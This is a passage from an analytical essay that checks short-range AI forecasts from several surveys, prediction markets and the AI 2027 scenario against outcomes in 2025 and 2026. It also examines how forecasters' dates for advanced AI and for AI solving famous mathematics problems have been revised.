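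Sacher and colleagues also used an economic model to calculate US growth in 2030 from each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, though neither group forecast these rates. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, members of the public who forecast growth directly gave a median of 2.4%, so much of the public's 5.4% probably comes from the model. According to PyTorchKR, different beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between the two groups' rates.

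Half the public respondents answered about 2027 and half about 2030, but staff answered only about 2030, so the survey can't show how the gap between insiders and outsiders differs between those dates. It also can't separate the effects of experience, interest and selection, because Anthropic's staff use its agents every day, benefit if it succeeds and chose to work there. Comparing staff with equally heavy users of AI at companies that don't build it would help separate these effects. Surveying new employees on their first day and again a year later would also help.

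## Short-range AI forecasts checked against 2025 and 2026

Financial interests, experience and question wording can all bias a forecast, but only the outcome shows whether it was too high or too low. Outcomes are now becoming available for forecasts made a year or two ahead. The most complete set comes from a survey of forecasts for 2025. All its questions had the same deadline and the organisers reported on every one, so forecasts that were exceeded early are not over-represented in the results.

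### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to the public, ran the survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among their contacts. After filtering, 421 respondents remained. Respondents could skip any question.

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that analysed the results with the organisers, 73% of these people claimed some professional or academic experience with AI, though usually five years or less. Most respondents expected AI to advance quickly. Half expected it to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

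The table compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the code supplied at the start, a score of 1 matches an expert's solution, and higher scores are possible. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
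| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

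The median forecasts for four of the five benchmarks were fairly close. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld outcome of 66.3% but later raised it to 72.6%, which increased that forecast's shortfall to almost 13 points. The fifth forecast, for Cybench, was 20 points too low.

In log-odds, respondents expected 99% of the actual gain on FrontierMath, 73% on OSWorld, 52% on Cybench and 144% on SWE-bench Verified. They overestimated the gain only on SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting score. People who think in percentage points tend to overestimate gains from a high starting score, although four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern. The SWE-bench forecast was also ambitious because all the models Epoch AI had tested on it had solved only 87% of the problems between them.

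Part of the Cybench error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave the best score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. Applying the same log-odds gain to 45% gives a forecast of 71%, which removes nearly half the error. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. Epoch AI found that forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made after it were about 10 points too high. The combined median fell between the two groups and almost exactly matched the outcome. The later group had also started from a high figure, since Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%.

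Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, which is close to perfect calibration, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. The hundreds of ranges are weaker evidence than they may appear, because everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes. A second surprise like Cybench would have lowered the 81% noticeably.

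People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance. A good forecast for 2025 is also a poor guide to who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. As Epoch AI points out, people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about human-level AI if some of them think benchmarks measure little of what it requires.

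The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. However, OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and in May the organisers said they wouldn't be able to resolve the weapons question. They eventually counted it as a yes.

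The survey's organisers had a stake in it. Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved while working at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of very rapid AI progress. For this reason, Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of Lifland's colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The organisers chose the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick favourable ones afterwards. But they chose them with a particular theory in mind, and about half the survey covers skills AI would need to speed up its own development.

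### Revenue and public concern

The revenue forecast was the survey's largest underestimate relative to the outcome, and it started from an outdated figure. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would bring the newer figure to about $22 billion. That is still more than $8 billion below the actual revenue, which multiplied by almost five.

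Some respondents may have thought the question was about revenue for the whole year, which is lower than December's revenue times twelve when a company is growing. Cotra read it that way, but explains in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that this probably didn't affect the resulting forecast of $17 billion. Cotra had multiplied the figure in the survey by an expected growth rate, which gives an annualized forecast under either reading.

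Cotra finished third in the survey despite missing badly on revenue and overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because Cotra answered a week before o3 was announced. Cotra notes that forecasters are usually accused of the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical usefulness.

Not all the practical questions had the same result, and respondents overestimated public concern about AI. The question on concern used Gallup's monthly polls, in which Americans name the country's most important problem. The share naming AI in 2025 depends on which months one averages, but even the 1% that Cotra gives for December is half the median forecast. Some respondents had predicted more than 5%, expecting job losses and fears about AI safety to dominate the news.

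This poll measures concern rather narrowly, because someone can become much more worried about AI and still name the cost of living as the country's main problem. A forecaster could therefore have been right that people would worry more about AI, and wrong only about how many would name it as the main problem.

### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

The AI Digest respondents were enthusiasts who volunteered. LEAP recruited a broader group of experts, and their benchmark forecasts have been much too low. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

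One reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the expert forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. A single result on so few problems has a standard error of around 12 percentage points. But Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, so the panel's error doesn't depend on one lucky result.

LEAP asked about FrontierMath in the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19%. The median expert expected a best score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 97% for 2030 but only 32% for the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In log-odds, it rose by about 4.2 in a little over a year, compared with the gain of about 2.5 that the median expert had expected over more than five years.

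These scores aren't strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong before then, so part of the later rise could come from the corrections.

Whether forecasts of AI use at work were too high or too low depends on the starting point. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that repeats LEAP's forecasts, gives the experts' medians as 4% of work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Todd puts the 2025 figure at 5.7%, which would make the forecast for that year too low.

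*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that respondents saw a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of a study. The revised study estimated use in November 2024 at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel expected use to double from 2% to 4%. If it actually rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, it grew by only about 39%, so the panel underestimated the level of use and overestimated its growth. This is a poor test of the respondents' judgment, however, because the 2025 figure of 5.7% falls within the revised range for 2024.

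LEAP's superforecasters underestimated revenue as well. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have also underestimated AI progress in other forecasts, including LEAP's forecast of METR task length and those in the XPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in the XPT, superforecasters underestimated AI progress most.

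### How closely events have followed AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Most dramatic forecasts are too vague to check along the way, but this one gave figures for particular months. The AI Futures Project has since graded it by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the scenario:

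pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months. These rounded dates give about a third of the predicted pace, while the AI Futures Project estimated 44%. Because the predicted interval was only two months, a difference of a few weeks in the dates changes the result a lot.

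AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 predicted. In the AI 2027 scenario, rapid advance starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027.

The overall figure depends heavily on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project instead averaged within each category first, so that computing power didn't dominate, which gave a pace between 58% and 66%. That choice is reasonable, and although the group was grading its own work, averaging all 15 would have made its predictions look more accurate.

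The individual results vary widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Progress on METR task length was 1.04 times as fast as in the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

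The lowest figure was 17%, for how much AI speeds up the company's own software research. In a reply to the newsletter Second Thoughts, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explained that the scenario had started from too high an estimate of this speed-up. The revised estimate rose about as steeply as predicted, but by the end of 2025 it had only just reached the level at which the scenario began. The pace formula counts a bad starting point as slow progress, so the 17% doesn't mean that the speed-up grew at a sixth of the expected rate. Outdated figures in the surveys similarly made growth look faster or slower than it was.

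In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The new assessment left out older predictions, including the disappointing ones for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that events had sped up. The largest error was now in the prediction about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the scenario used. The AI Futures Project also judged that China hadn't yet merged its AI companies' projects into a national effort, a step the scenario had placed in mid-2026.

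A pace below 100% also doesn't show that the forecasters were too optimistic. *AI 2027* describes the course of events its writers considered most likely, which can put an event much earlier than their median date for it. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in each of the next few years. Their scenario would put the event in 2027, the most likely year, even though their median is 2029 and they think there is a 70% chance that it will come after 2027. Lifland's median for an AI that programs better than any human was 2030.

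This defence works less well for predictions only a few months ahead, such as the SWE-bench prediction, which was simply too high. A benchmark score due by summer leaves little room for a long delay, so the most likely value and the median should be close together.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Todd's October 2026 review found that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had also made five formal forecasts that could be judged. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and the other two showed much faster progress than he expected. He attributes his early errors partly to being unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

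The ranking of the groups is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because AI progressed faster than nearly everyone expected. That result favors the groups that expected the most progress, whether they had better reasons or were just more optimistic. If progress had been slow, the same forecasts would have put superforecasters ahead. In the AI Digest survey, where forecasters erred in both directions, people who expected human-level AI early did about as well as those who expected it late.

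Todd also wrote before many of the forecasts were due, when underestimates were easier to spot than overestimates. For example, he thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be too high, but nobody could confirm this in October. He also has some interest in the conclusion. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he admits to large errors, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

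Progress in mathematics has been faster than almost anyone expected. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the seven by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The LEAP forecast works out at about 6% a year, which means success this early would be unlikely but far from impossible.

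Cotra listed five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't manage by the end of 2026, giving each prediction about an 80% chance of being right. The tasks included organising a 100-guest wedding, playing a complicated new video game as well as a top player, and writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. The prediction about the paper now looks wrong, but this alone isn't a sign of poor calibration, since Cotra expected about one of the five to fail.

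By contrast, Todd suggests that what company leaders publicly said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous site that tracks prominent predictions, shows a much worse record. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The four failures were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and three predictions by company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

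Both records can be right. The site counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a failure, just like one that never comes true, while Todd was judging the length of the delay. Both records also rely on a few predictions chosen because they were well known. The site's stated policy is to pick the loudest ones, which are probably bolder than most of these people's forecasts.

Neither record covers the leaders' most important claims. The Forecasting Research Institute lists several from 2025. Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Altman thought human-level AI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second presidential term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated it was five to ten years away. The deadlines for these predictions haven't passed. Under Todd's rule, something predicted to happen in two years would take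 between two and six, but the rule is based on much shorter predictions and may not hold for longer ones.

### Which half of Amara's law?

One LEAP expert invoked the idea behind Amara's law to argue that office jobs would survive the next few years. The expert recalled that a 1995 forecast of e-commerce passing 5% of sales by 2000 would have been far too high, while the same forecast for 2010 would have been too low. If AI follows this pattern, short-range forecasts of its effects should be too high. The results so far depend on the type of question:

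| Type of question | Forecasts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI Digest, for 2025 | Two about right, two too low, one too high |
| Benchmarks | LEAP, for 2026 and 2030 | Too low |
| Revenue | AI Digest, Cotra, LEAP's superforecasters | Too low |
| Use at work | LEAP, for 2025 | Level too low, growth perhaps too high |
| Public attention | AI Digest, Cotra, *AI 2027* | Too high |
| Major milestones | Company leaders, for 2025 | Mostly too early |

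The forecasts of public attention and the company leaders' milestones support the first half of the law. But the three forecasts of public attention aren't independent, because they come from an overlapping group of people who think about AI all day and may overestimate how much other people think about it.

Revenue is the clearest evidence against the first half. It depends on customers as well as the technology, so delays in adoption should have kept it below the forecasts. Instead, even people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted only about half of the actual revenue. But customers can pay for AI long before it changes how much they produce. Todd notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and that he and most other forecasters had expected this. The delay may therefore come after firms start paying for AI, while they work out how to use it well.

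None of these forecasts properly tests the second half of Amara's law, which is about the long run. LEAP's forecasts for 2030 were made about five years ahead, and some have already proved too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, though, the same experts' forecasts for 2026 were also too low. This counts against the law and suggests that they underestimated the pace of progress from the start.

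## Distant dates for advanced AI and how they have been revised

The LEAP experts' benchmark forecasts for 2026 were too low, so their dates for much more capable AI may be too late as well. Nobody can check a date of 2050 yet, but there is some evidence about how forecasters judge the distant future. They keep revising such dates, and AI has already solved some famous mathematical problems that most of them expected it to solve much later.

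### What the LEAP panel expected in spring 2026

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The full definition requires the system to be on sale, to beat professionals' 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and to cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A majority of the panel also has to agree that such a system exists.

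According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, if AGI arrives by then, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the last three figures by 0.8 gives rough overall probabilities:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance | Annual hazard since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% |
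| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

The first hazard is measured from 2026. Between 2039 and 2050, the chance that AGI has still not arrived falls from 80% to 60%, so the annual hazard is 1 − (0.6/0.8)^(1/11), or 2.6%. The overall chance of arrival doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, seven years after the date in the institute's headline finding.

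The hazard is lowest in the years closest to the survey. That makes sense if AI still has a long way to go, because AGI in 2028 would need much faster progress than AGI in 2045. But the hazard hardly varies after 2039. Someone with a definite idea of what AI still lacks, and how long that will take to develop, would probably expect AGI to be much more likely in some decades than in others. The superforecasters' answers were similar, with the same 80% and a median of 2047.

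In the same survey, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated METR task length for December 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, and a model had nearly reached both figures before the survey closed. Todd forecast six hours, and in October considered that on track. The survey's underestimates matter more for the 20% chance by 2039 than for the later figures, because the early years depend most on how fast AI is improving now. They don't show how long AI will need to master every office job at an acceptable cost.

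LEAP also repeated a question from its first survey, nine months earlier, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

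Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of these experts whose most likely level was 8 grew from 38% to 53%. Individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

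### The revision test

Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something new, but they shouldn't know in advance which way the forecasts will change on average. If someone puts an event at 20% today and expects to put it at 30% next year, they already have a reason to say more than 20% now. Repeated revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to evidence, or started with a bias that the evidence is gradually correcting.

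In symbols, let πₜ be the probability a forecaster gives at time *t*. For a sound forecaster, the average of the next forecast, given everything known now, equals the present one:

E[πₜ₊₁ | information at t] = πₜ

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used the property to derive a test of how much people change their minds. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. On average, a sound forecaster's total movement equals the fall in their uncertainty.

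Their example is a person who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is a tail, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, so the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If the first toss is a head, the forecast rises to 50%, and the second toss sends it to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The starting uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, also 3/16, and the uncertainty always ends at zero.

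Someone whose forecasts move more, on average, than their uncertainty falls is changing their mind without learning enough to justify it. Augenblick and Rabin examined over 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014 and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. So even on questions that resolve fairly soon, forecasters tend to overreact to news or forget what they knew before.

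The test is harder to apply to AI dates, partly because "on average" doesn't mean "usually". Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, which gives it an 18.3% chance of happening within ten years. If a year passes without it, the chance by the same deadline falls to 16.6%. The forecast has a 98% chance of falling this way and a 2% chance of jumping to 100% because the event happens. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 18.3%, so the forecaster is sound despite being almost sure that the next revision will be downward. Their median date also moves a year later with every year that passes without the event. The passage of time can therefore explain a run of revisions towards later dates, but not a run towards earlier ones.

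Excessive revision is also harder to detect in dates than in probabilities, because dates have no fixed range. A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, so several large swings are suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no series of expected values, however erratic, can be shown to move too much unless the tester knows how uncertain the person was. A forecaster who moves from 2035 to 2030 and back may be overreacting, or may be very uncertain and responding to important news.

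### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have left an unusually full record of their revisions. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than LEAP's. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

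| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his date for advanced AI earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had an even chance of going either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. This is suggestive at most, particularly because few people who moved their dates far into the future would become professional AI forecasters.

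Some of Lifland's early statements gave a probability for a fixed year, which allows a better test. In 2021 he thought transformative AI had a chance of more than 10% by 2036, and in July 2022 he put it at about 20%. By January 2026 his median for AGI was 2035, so his chance by 2036 had passed 50%. If he started at 10%, a sound forecaster in his position should reach 50% at most about one time in five. Half of the forecasts that reach 50% should come true, so if more than one in five reached it, the event would happen more than 10% of the time and the starting figure would have been too low. Lifland's climb is therefore mildly surprising for a sound forecaster but far from proof of bias, and "transformative AI" in 2021 may not have meant quite what he means by AGI today.

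Some of the changes in Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates came from their methods and the people around them rather than from news about AI. Lifland says that in 2021 he assumed people working on AI were biased towards early dates, and that in 2022 he realised he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He attributes a subsequent revision partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In 2025 he moved his date later after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model, and again when a new model gave later results. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date later mainly because of an argument that Lifland had helped to develop, so the two records are not independent.

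In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier, reversing the direction of their previous revisions. They were forecasting the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Based on newer measurements from METR, both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought AI would need to reach for this milestone, at 80% success, from about three years to one.

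In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved these dates earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. They also specified that their forecasts would from then on assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before and that some of them had already been making the assumption. Part of the August change may therefore come from the change in what was being forecast.

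The largest revision came three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now thought it likely that in 2027 a company would be better off with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AGI would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

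A forecaster surprised by a result they gave less than a 4% chance was either unlucky or too confident in their model, and Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in theirs. The surprising result is also an estimate rather than an outcome. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and its 80% figure was a guess. If later measurements favour the low end, the dates should move back. A sound November forecast already allows for that, and for the true figure being higher.

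The direction of past revisions didn't reliably predict the direction of later ones. Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier until 2022, later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. Someone who expected further delays because of the 2025 revisions would have been wrong within months.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has a question on when someone will publicly announce a single general AI system that passes several tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules. One test is a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio in which expert questioning fails to distinguish the system from a person. A system could meet LEAP's standard for office work without passing this test, so the two sets of dates concern different events.

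In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By late October, it had moved to June 2033. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032. After the AI Futures Project's November update, the Metaculus median was back at April 2030.

The forecasters' median date for general AI was April 2030 in early 2025, and nearly two years later it had returned to April 2030. In early 2025 they had also given a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 2026, and it didn't. If they had ruled out those dates and kept the rest of the forecast unchanged, the new median would be the point that originally had a cumulative probability of 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. The old forecast put 50% at April 2030 and 75% at April 2038, so the new median would fall in about 2033 or 2034.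 The return to April 2030 therefore means that the forecasters had become more optimistic about the speed of progress by three or four years.

The forecast for Metaculus' second, easier question, about "weakly general" AI, moved much more over the long run. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reports that the July 2023 forecast was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. By mid-2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had moved later, to May 2027. A 25-year shift within three and a half years is hard to explain unless the 2020 forecasters were very unsure, had badly misjudged the technology, or had mostly been replaced by different people. The number of participants on the general AI question grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 between early 2025 and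 late 2026, so changes in who was forecasting could also account for some of the movement in that question's forecast.

Other groups also moved their dates earlier when language models improved. Grace and colleagues found that the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts brought their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. These groups were all reacting to the same few systems, so their revisions are closer to one large surprise than to many separate confirmations that earlier forecasts had put the dates too late.

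### Famous problems in mathematics

Two groups of forecasters gave dates or probabilities for AI solving a famous mathematical problem, and AI has since solved more than one such problem. The forecasts are hard to compare without looking closely at what each group was asked.

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date of about 2054 was for AI solving an unsolved problem. Todd describes it as a problem "like" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, so another of similar importance would presumably count.

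LEAP's question covered a narrower set of problems but a broader role for AI. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, it asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If each deadline is the end of the year, these imply an annual hazard of about 4.5% through 2027, 4% from 2028 through 2030, and nearly 7% from 2031 through 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

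Experts who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 18 months. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. They also doubted that doing well on problems with known solutions was a sign of the creativity that new mathematics needs. Todd had expected a larger gap between the two as well.

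In September 2026, about two months after the 18-month period ended, AI from OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the long-standing problems resolved with substantial help from AI, which is close to LEAP's wording. LEAP counted AI-assisted solutions, so Alpöge's part in the proof doesn't matter for its question, but it could matter for a question about what AI can do alone.

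Mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters, so knowing the subject well evidently didn't help much in predicting when AI would master it. After OpenAI announced solutions to many more open problems on October 6, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a technique from his own papers in the solutions to two quite different problems.

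If an event has a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, it has about a 4% chance of happening in the 21 months from December 2024 to September 2026. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance for a slightly longer period.

LEAP's near-term forecasts may partly reflect how long the Millennium prizes take to be awarded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers them, waits at least two years after publication before awarding one, and its only previous award took more than seven. Many of the experts with low forecasts thought this made a positive resolution by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. If LEAP does wait for the prize, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though the solutions appeared in 2026, and the 10% forecast will look suitably cautious because of the award delay rather than the limits of AI.

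If LEAP instead accepts the solutions now, the Brier scores are 0.81 for the 2027 forecast, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. The 2040 forecast has by far the best score, but all three scores come from a single event. Had AI first solved such a problem in 2041, the scores would have been 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, and the 2027 forecast would have had the best score. When an event happens before all the deadlines, the forecast with the latest deadline scores best because it always has the highest probability.

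### Why early checks catch only slow forecasts

The mathematics forecasts proved too slow decades before 2054, but it is too early for them to have proved too fast. If AI had solved nothing, a forecaster who gave a 95% chance by 2040 would still have 14 years to be proved right.

Distant forecasts can look too pessimistic when they are judged early. If a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years, with a constant hazard rate, about nine should arrive in the first two years. The median date for each of those nine will have been at least 13 years too late, while none of the other 91 forecasts can yet be shown to be too optimistic. A reader who looks only at the settled cases will conclude that the panel always underestimates progress.

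A fair check compares the number of early arrivals with the number implied by the panel's own probabilities. Here, nine out of 100 would match those probabilities, and 30 would be a sign of real bias. The milestones also have to be chosen in advance. With 30 unrelated milestones, each as unlikely to come early as the mathematics one seemed in December 2024, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would arrive within 21 months, so picking that one out afterwards would prove very little. The mathematics case is better evidence because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* made the Millennium forecast one of its main results in November 2025, before anyone knew the outcome.

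A forecast of a level on a set date, such as METR task length in December 2026, can be checked when that date arrives. Nearly all AGI forecasts instead predict when something will happen, and these can't be checked as evenly because an early date can be proved wrong sooner than a late one.

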